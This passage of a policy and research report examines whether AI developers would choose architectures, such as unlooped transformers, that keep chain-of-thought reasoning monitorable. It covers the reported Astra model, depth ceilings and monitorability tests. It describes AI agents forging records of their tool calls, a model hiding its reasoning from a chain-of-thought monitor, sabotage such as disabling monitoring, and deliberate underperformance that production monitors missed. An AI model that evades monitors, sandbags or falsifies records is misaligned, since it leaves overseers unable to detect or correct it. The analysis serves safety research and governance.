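A block looped four times performs like one about 1.9 times its size (4^0.46) but takes four times the compute. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million and took as much compute to train as one with a billion. In these experiments, avoiding loops would have saved compute, and the only drawback would have been higher memory use.

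Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, reached a similar conclusion from nearly 600 training runs on dense models with up to 919 million parameters. They calculated how much training compute a model uses for each effective parameter, relative to a model without loops:

| Loops | Relative compute per effective parameter |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 2.38 |
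| 16 | 4.34 |

These figures assume that the training signal passes back through every loop. If it skips some loops, the figure for eight loops falls to 1.58, still well above the figure for two. In a direct test, a two-loop model with 344 million parameters reached a loss of 2.36, and an ordinary model with 471 million reached 2.37. The looped model was 27% smaller but used 8% more compute.

Looping is worth more when memory limits the size of the model, as on a phone. *Parcae* (2026) found that, at fixed sizes of 140 and 370 million parameters, using more loops and fewer training tokens gave a lower loss for the same compute. The best number of loops grew roughly 2.5 times for each tenfold increase in compute. Xiong and colleagues predict slower growth, about 1.7 times. Either way, a small model loses more by not looping if it trains for a long time.

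Looping can also reduce the amount of training text a model needs. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared ordinary models trained on 160 tokens per parameter with two-loop models trained on 80. The looped models reached a given loss with less compute and fewer tokens. This matters to developers who train small models for unusually long so that they take less compute to run. But the gains levelled off or reversed with many loops, and ordinary looping slows text generation in proportion to the number of loops.

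The Meta team also improved a faster variant that runs all the loops at once. Each loop starts from the current token's embedding and the previous loop's result for the preceding token. Each handover moves up one loop, so the chain of computation that isn't written out as text still ends at the last loop. This makes the variant about as deep as ordinary looping and avoids the danger of a chain that grows with the text.

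*SMELT* provides the strongest evidence that banning looping would make training less efficient. The researchers ran the middle half of an MoE model's layers twice, made the hidden states narrower to save compute, and added experts to restore the number of parameters. The looped and ordinary models then had nearly the same compute per token, total parameters and memory for attention values. On models with up to 54 billion parameters, looping reduced the training compute needed to reach a given loss by 6.8% to 18.0%, so training without looping takes 1.07 to 1.22 times as much compute.

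This disadvantage may grow with larger compute budgets. The looped models' reducible loss had an exponent of 0.250, compared with 0.237 for the ordinary ones, and the estimated saving rose by about eight percentage points between budgets of 10^20 and 10^21 operations. Extrapolating to 10^22 gives a saving of 20% to 24%, but two of the three uncertainty intervals extend to zero.

Even so, a developer could keep this saving by allowing a modest amount of looping, while still ruling out designs that make a model hundreds of times deeper. Running half the layers twice makes the model about 1.5 times as deep, and three or four loops did worse than two at the same compute. Adding ordinary layers didn't reproduce the gain. In a smaller test, an ordinary 18-layer model had a higher loss than a 12-layer one, while 12 layers looped to make 18 did better than both. None of these experiments measures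 what a latent chain of thought would save.

### Costs that the loss does not show

A concept bottleneck needs labels for its training text. One pass of Guide Labs' annotator over Steerling's training text takes about 1.5 × 10^21 operations, or 2% of Steerling's training compute. Having to choose the list of concepts before training is a greater burden. If developers later discover a kind of misbehaviour that the list doesn't cover, they have to label text for it and train the model further.

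Later stages of training also have to preserve the concepts. For instruction training, Madsen and colleagues labelled every turn of the example conversations, adapted the chat format to track which tokens belonged to which concepts, and kept the concept losses switched on. They stopped after this stage, but leading developers go on to use a great deal of reinforcement learning. Nobody knows how much extra work it would take to keep a concept module meaningful during reinforcement learning.

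New architectures also fail in new ways. Steerling's main training run took 21 days on 320 GPUs. In the final third, the named and unnamed parts began to carry overlapping information, which earlier small-scale tests hadn't revealed. Changes to the next stage of training reduced the overlap, but a developer spending a hundred times as much on a training run would be taking a larger risk.

A readable architecture can have a low compute-equivalent cost, counted in operations, and still be slow or expensive to run. Tree layers, for example, lose much of their theoretical speedup on graphics processors.

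### The designs side by side

The next table puts the available figures on one scale. Where researchers reported only a loss or perplexity, the conversion uses a total-loss exponent of 0.060, the value for the ordinary left-to-right models in the Steerling study. These conversions are rough, especially for the late-fusion transformer, which was trained on children's stories and had fewer parameters than its comparison model.

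| Design | Reported cost | Compute-equivalent cost | Largest test | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MoE | Under 1% more computation, similar loss | About 1.01 | 1.4 billion parameters | Javat and Kazakov |
| Selective gradient masking | Same as losing 5% of training compute | About 1.05 | 254 million | Shilov and colleagues |
| Monet | About 8% more computation, slightly lower scores | Above 1.08 | 4.1 billion | Park and colleagues |
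| MoE-X, compared with an ordinary MoE | Loss from 1.5% lower to 1.8% higher | About 0.8 to 1.35 | 555 million active | Yang and colleagues |
| Tree layers of depth 4 | Loss 1.7% higher | About 1.3 | 1.3 billion | Sedghi and colleagues |
| Late-fusion transformer | Loss 5% higher | About 2.3 | 18.5 million | Kerce and Fox |
| Weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | 100 to 1,000 | Tens of millions of nonzero parameters | Gao, Rajaram and colleagues |
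| Concept module in Steerling | Average score 11% below models with more compute | Unknown | 8 billion | Madsen and colleagues |
| Dense model without looping | 37% more parameters for nearly the same loss | About 1 | 919 million | Xiong and colleagues |
| MoE model without looping | Loses a saving of 6.8% to 18.0% | 1.07 to 1.22 | 54 billion in total | *SMELT* |

The only figures on how much capability each readable design loses come from its developers. They had more reason to tune their own design carefully than to tune the ordinary model they compared it with, so the true loss may be larger. Better software and more experience with these designs could reduce the loss.

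The methods near the top of the table, which have low capability penalties, also help a monitor relatively little. SA-MoE makes routing decisions traceable but doesn't give any expert a meaning, and selective gradient masking confines a subject to certain weights but doesn't ensure that those weights stay inactive on other text. Weight-sparse transformers have circuits that a person can follow from one neuron to the next, but their capability penalty is by far the largest.

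## Whether AI developers would choose architectures for monitorability

Developers usually choose the architecture that performs best for the compute it uses. In a July 2025 paper, Korbak and 40 colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, urged developers to create tests of monitorability too, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and use them when deciding what to train and release. They gave the example of a developer considering whether to go ahead with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, then explaining its decision in the system card if it releases the model.

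Korbak and colleagues' paper makes a mild request. The researchers signed it as individuals, so it doesn't bind their employers. They also warned that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought could rule out training methods that make models safer. A commenter on a forum post about the paper welcomed it as a start, but pointed out that it creates common knowledge of the danger without committing anyone to anything.

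In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published an *Issue Brief* on chain-of-thought monitorability. The Forum recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until interpretability methods offer similar insight. Ordinary transformers and MoE models both qualify. The Forum adds that a developer might give up a slight gain in capability to keep the reasoning readable, but that other considerations may override its recommendations.

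### The Astra case

The first public test of these ideas came that September. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Its source was an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development, according to Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model does in hidden states instead of words.)

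*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) quotes several critics, including Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Marcus (2026) made the same charge in *Red Alert*. Some of the experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

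The industry probably had no red line against looping. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to weigh such a choice and document it, and the Forum had stated a preference with exceptions. Neither had prohibited or limited looping, so OpenAI could have gone against the spirit of both documents without breaking a rule.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, replied within a day that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He added that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to this statement. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information had reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique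 to keep the chain of thought legible.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports UK AISI's measurement of how well models solve competition mathematics without written reasoning. Astra's time horizon, the length of problem it solves half the time, was 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI cautions that the figure may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called the new ability "extremely concerning", as Semafor reported in *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026).

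Astra can also control what appears in its chain of thought. Astra followed instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought in 60.9% of cases where the chain was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else. Its chain of thought was about sunlight, a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but it still gave the right answer.

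The public evidence about Astra varies a great deal in quality:

| Claim about Astra | Support |
|---|---|
| It loops some of its layers | An anonymous source, and Pachocki did not deny it |
| It makes three or four loops | A guess in the forum post on Astra's architecture |
| OpenAI limited looping to keep the reasoning readable | The Information's report, and Kahn's summary of what OpenAI researchers said |
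| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement, without figures |
| Its chain of thought is harder to monitor | Test results in the system card |
| Architecture did not cause its greater control over its chain of thought | OpenAI's statement in the system card, without supporting data |

### Whether looping made Astra harder to monitor

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't check Pachocki's comparison. Even if it is accurate, a factor of two could matter. The forum post cites a rough estimate, based on open models, that 1.3 times as many layers are enough to double the time horizon without written reasoning. The jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes is about 3.1 doublings, so by this estimate a model with about 2.3 times as many layers as Sol (1.3^3.1) could have made the jump through depth alone.

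There are good reasons to doubt that depth alone explains the improvement in unwritten reasoning. The estimate has several confounders, a repeated layer probably helps less than a new one, and Sol's depth is unknown. Better pretraining also improves unwritten reasoning. But Pachocki's statement does not rule out that architecture contributed.

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but it makes no such statement about the gain in unwritten reasoning, so architecture could still be a cause of that gain. Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of the decline in monitorability. OpenAI's lifecycle study, which Pachocki helped to lead, later found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning.

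Greenblatt's main objection is that OpenAI might later be able to run a looped model for more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, whereas it can't add layers to an ordinary model once it has finished training. Competition could then push up the number of loops. Huginn, an academic model, can make effective use of 64 loops, although its developers rarely used that many in training. But the largest looped model in the published literature, with 20 billion parameters, uses only two loops, and *SMELT* found that three or four did worse than two for the same compute. If that also holds for much larger models, developers will have little reason to add many more loops.

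### Five kinds of rule

A company or a regulator that wanted monitorability to influence the choice of architecture could adopt one of these rules:

- a ban on certain designs, such as latent chains of thought;
- a ceiling on opaque serial depth;
- a minimum score on monitorability tests, such as those that OpenAI introduced in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025);
- a duty to publish depth and test results;
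- a tie-break that favours the more monitorable of two otherwise equal designs.

Suppose a developer is choosing between three designs. An ordinary 60-layer transformer does so much reasoning without writing it down that it scores badly on monitorability tests. A model that runs 60 layers twice scores well. A model with a latent chain of thought of 1,000 steps is the most capable but scores badly. The formula for NLS depth gives 5,340, 10,680 and 5.34 million, respectively. The ceiling in the table below is 17,000, which no open model with a written chain of thought exceeds.

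| Rule | Ordinary transformer | Two loops | Latent chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on latent reasoning | Allowed | Depends on the wording | Forbidden |
| Depth ceiling of 17,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Minimum test score | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Public reporting | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but outsiders would know |
| Tie-break | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, because it is more capable |

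The first two rules would allow the ordinary transformer, even though it is hard to monitor. OpenAI describes Astra in close to these terms, presenting its depth as unremarkable and admitting that its monitorability has fallen. The tie-break places little burden on developers because two designs rarely perform equally well, so it almost never applies.

A depth ceiling may also have to be very low to do much good. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI asked experts in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what circuits of a given size and depth can compute, and reports that they see little value in a higher limit. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound", apparently counting layers rather than individual operations.

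The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents faked records of their own tool calls, gives a practical reason for caution. An agent that could plan such a forgery without writing the plan down might gain a hidden place to continue reasoning, so it wouldn't need to work out its whole scheme in a single forward pass. The forum post guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little for a robust plan of this kind, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. If so, a ceiling on depth could exclude the most dangerous designs but still allow others that are substantially harder to monitor.

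A minimum score measures something closer to what matters, but someone has to set it. OpenAI writes in the system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It doesn't specify the limit there. A model might also recognise a test, reason openly during it, and hide more of its reasoning in real use. When OpenAI prompted Astra to be less monitorable in impossible coding tasks, a monitor caught fewer of its hacks. Prompting it to be more monitorable didn't help.

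### Redwood's reporting proposal

Public reporting would let outsiders see what developers are choosing, though it would not settle how much monitorability is enough. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, describes how such reporting could work.

The proposal is for AI companies and covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that a company uses only internally. Redwood wants to include these prototypes because researchers could study a new architecture before a company depends on it, and because it is cheaper to abandon a design early in development.

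Companies would do three things:

1. They would regularly report the opaque serial depth of these models, including the deepest one in significant use and the ones their staff use most. They would also say whether their agents exchange hidden states with each other or store memories in a form that people can't read.
2. About every six months, they would publish what they know about how architecture and training affect monitorability. Ideally they would also run stress tests, in which a model tries to complete a secret harmful task without alerting a monitor.
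3. They would publish a policy that says which architectures they consider risky, what evidence would show that such an architecture is safe to use, and how they trade performance against monitorability. They would also disclose roughly how much of their research effort goes into these architectures.

Outside evaluators would check the reports. They could check the reported depth by interviewing employees, without needing to see the architecture, and the company would let staff report false statements to them directly. To check the reported monitorability, they would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings with trade secrets removed.

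The stress tests would become harder in stages. Testers would first ask the model to avoid being caught, then search for the prompt that best helps it do so, and then train it to evade the monitor. Redwood thinks some training is necessary because a model might otherwise hide its ability by doing badly on purpose.

Redwood also suggests giving depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, with both depths calculated the same way. Pachocki's statement about Astra has almost this form, but he compared Astra with a secret model. A statement such as "twice as deep as Gemma 3 27B" would have revealed little about Astra's design, and anyone could have checked what it meant.

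A depth figure can still miss hidden communication between agents. Redwood notes that agents could share parts of their stored attention values, which might let them communicate this way with only a small increase in depth. It therefore proposes also comparing how much a new method improves a model's benchmark scores with and without written reasoning. This comparison would reveal a method that mainly helps the model reason without writing, whatever its depth.

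The proposal depends on companies agreeing to it, and interviews are weaker evidence than inspections. A company could also report accurately and still build a very deep model.

### Binding the architecture or the result

The post *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, argues for a rule about results. Under his proposal, companies would use a model internally only if it can't complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it, even when testers try hard to get it to succeed. The monitor could use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice.

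Hubinger argues that hidden reasoning matters almost entirely because it makes sabotage easier to hide. People who favour latent reasoning often say that better interpretability will keep such models safe. If they are right, the models should pass the test. If a model fails, the company can improve its monitors or undo the change that caused the problem.

One commenter prefers a rule about architecture to the test, mainly because of how companies would behave. The rule applies before a company pays for the training run. By the time the company can run the test, it has already paid, and many of its staff want to release the model. They would argue over how hard the testers should have tried and whether an improved monitor is good enough. Retraining with a different architecture is extremely expensive, so the company would probably make a small repair and release the model.

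The commenter also points out that sabotage tests cover only misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for, whereas a chain of thought sometimes reveals things nobody was testing for. A new architecture might also make unwritten reasoning improve faster from one model to the next without an immediate jump, in which case the first model would pass the tests. By the time the trend was clear, the company might have built several generations on the new design.

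Hubinger answers that getting a design withdrawn is easier once there is clear evidence that it does harm. The commenter agrees that evidence would help but doubts it will arrive in time, and suggests combining both kinds of rule.

Astra's release supports each side on a different point. Much as the commenter predicts, OpenAI found a serious decline in monitorability after training and released the model anyway, on the grounds that it behaved better than Sol in alignment tests. But if OpenAI is right about Astra's depth, a moderate rule about architecture wouldn't have prevented the release either, and only a test of results could have.

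It is also hard to say whether Astra would pass Hubinger's test, because a company could cite one monitoring result to claim a pass and a critic could cite another to dispute it. OpenAI gave Astra ordinary coding tasks in a copy of the company's systems, along with secret instructions to do something harmful, such as disabling monitoring. A monitor with access to everything and an allowance for many false alarms missed almost none of the sabotage. OpenAI's production monitors sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority, which alerts the security team. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge, the first layer of the production system flagged almost none of this deliberate underperformance.

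### What developers gain and lose

MoE models spread because they save compute, and any improvement in the readability of their neurons was a side effect. Developers likewise adopted chain of thought because it makes models more capable, and it happened to give monitors something to read. Neither case shows that a developer would give up performance for monitorability.

Looping tests this more directly because it saves computing power but may make models harder to monitor. Kahn writes that studies have found savings of 50% to 90%, far more than the 6.8% to 18.0% in *SMELT*. Even the smaller savings would be worth $68 million to $180 million on a $1 billion training run. Kahn mentions another commercial advantage. If less of a model's reasoning is visible, competitors find it harder to copy the model's abilities by training on that reasoning.

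Developers sometimes make sacrifices for monitorability. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly so that nobody would feel pressure to train it to look good, and secondarily to prevent copying. With Astra, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all outside use that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. But these measures are easier to accept than a less efficient architecture. A company can add a monitor after training, adjust it every week and switch it off if it doesn't work, whereas it has to commit to an architecture before it knows how good the model will be.

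Incidents can change this calculation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened at Hugging Face. A company that has been through such an investigation has an obvious reason to keep the reasoning readable. So far, OpenAI's visible response has been stricter isolation and much more monitoring. It had probably settled Astra's architecture before the incident in July, so its next models will be better evidence of whether the incident affected its designs.

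Customer demand currently seems to work against monitorable architectures. According to Kahn, many businesses complain about the price of using the best models, which favours efficient designs. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that auditors, insurers and large buyers could reward models with traceable internal parts. For example, an insurer might charge less if it could examine the circuits that matter for safety. The argument is plausible, but they give no example of a buyer or insurer who has done this, and they expect developers to resist to protect their intellectual property.

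Pachocki may offer the strongest commercial argument. He expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. If a company refused to train or release models it couldn't monitor, a more monitorable architecture would let it move faster, and avoiding a delay of several months would matter more than saving 10% of compute. This argument works only if companies do hold models back. Pachocki writes that OpenAI will withhold further scaling when necessary, but he also wants widely mandated safety standards, enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. A shared standard would reduce the competitive disadvantage, because every company under it would face the same burden.

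### What European law asks for

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, observes that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to send the kind of report that Korbak and colleagues recommended to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it.

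For their most advanced models, signatories to the Code send the AI Office a report that includes a high-level description of the architecture and how it differs from that of their earlier models. The AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation on the architecture, the number of parameters and the reasons for key design choices. The Code mentions transparency into chains of thought as one of several emerging safety measures a company could use.

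The AI Office may therefore know from OpenAI's filing whether Astra loops, even though the public doesn't. But the Code doesn't require developers to report opaque serial depth or meet a minimum level of monitorability. OpenAI could give a "high-level description" of Astra as a transformer with some repeated layers and omit the number of loops. Under Redwood's proposal, OpenAI would publish a figure for Astra's opaque serial depth.

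### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic have done

Google DeepMind researchers introduced opaque serial depth in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, but their figures are for open models such as Gemma, not for Gemini, the company's main product. Google DeepMind also built DiffusionGemma before testing whether people could read what it passes between its steps.

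Anthropic researchers also signed the 2025 paper. Hubinger's proposal would give a company credit for better monitors, so it fits Anthropic's work on translating hidden states into text. But the proposal is his own, and Anthropic has not announced it as policy. Neither company seems to have published the depth of its leading models or named a depth it would not exceed.

### Better monitors for ordinary models

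Developers who want safer models might do better to ignore architecture and improve their monitors. A better monitor can protect existing models, including those not designed for monitoring, and developers can retrain it when a new kind of attack appears. Good monitors are already cheap to run, and companies have measured their error rates on real traffic. Nobody has shown that MoE-X, Monet or Steerling helps a monitor catch more harmful runs. A developer who committed to one of them would also have to start again if a more efficient architecture appeared.

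The results for Astra strengthen this argument. When OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote much less, and some of its successful attacks involved no written reasoning at all. A monitor that could also see its actions caught every one. In OpenAI's tests without deliberate evasion, monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. According to Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI might also monitor hidden states as well as the chain of thought, or get models to write out more of their reasoning. Neither these methods nor monitoring actions requires a new architecture.

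Monitoring a model's actions is least effective against misbehaviour that looks innocent. A model that deliberately does poor safety research acts like one that isn't very good at it, so a monitor needs evidence about the model's reasons. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures on questions about dangerous knowledge, even when Sol had instructions to hide them, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Probes and translated hidden states might provide the missing evidence, but the probes' developers have mostly tested them on misuse by users, and Anthropic doesn't yet trust the translations as a main defence.

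One of OpenAI's tests suggests that limited depth still makes models easier to monitor. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve difficult mathematics problems while it worked on software, and chose problems that Astra could solve only by writing out between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with access to everything detected the extra work every time. So far, Astra can't disguise long reasoning as something else, although it can hide short reasoning by not writing it out. A latent chain of thought would let it hide long reasoning the same way.

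The argument for relying on better monitors is therefore much stronger against concept bottlenecks and readable experts, which would add an unproven signal, than against depth limits, which preserve a signal that today's best monitors use. The Frontier Model Forum's norm leaves room for better monitors, since it applies only until interpretability catches up. A developer that keeps its models shallow can drop that limit when probes or translations prove reliable. A developer that adopts latent reasoning first and then finds that its monitors don't work would have to train a new model with an architecture its competitors have already abandoned.
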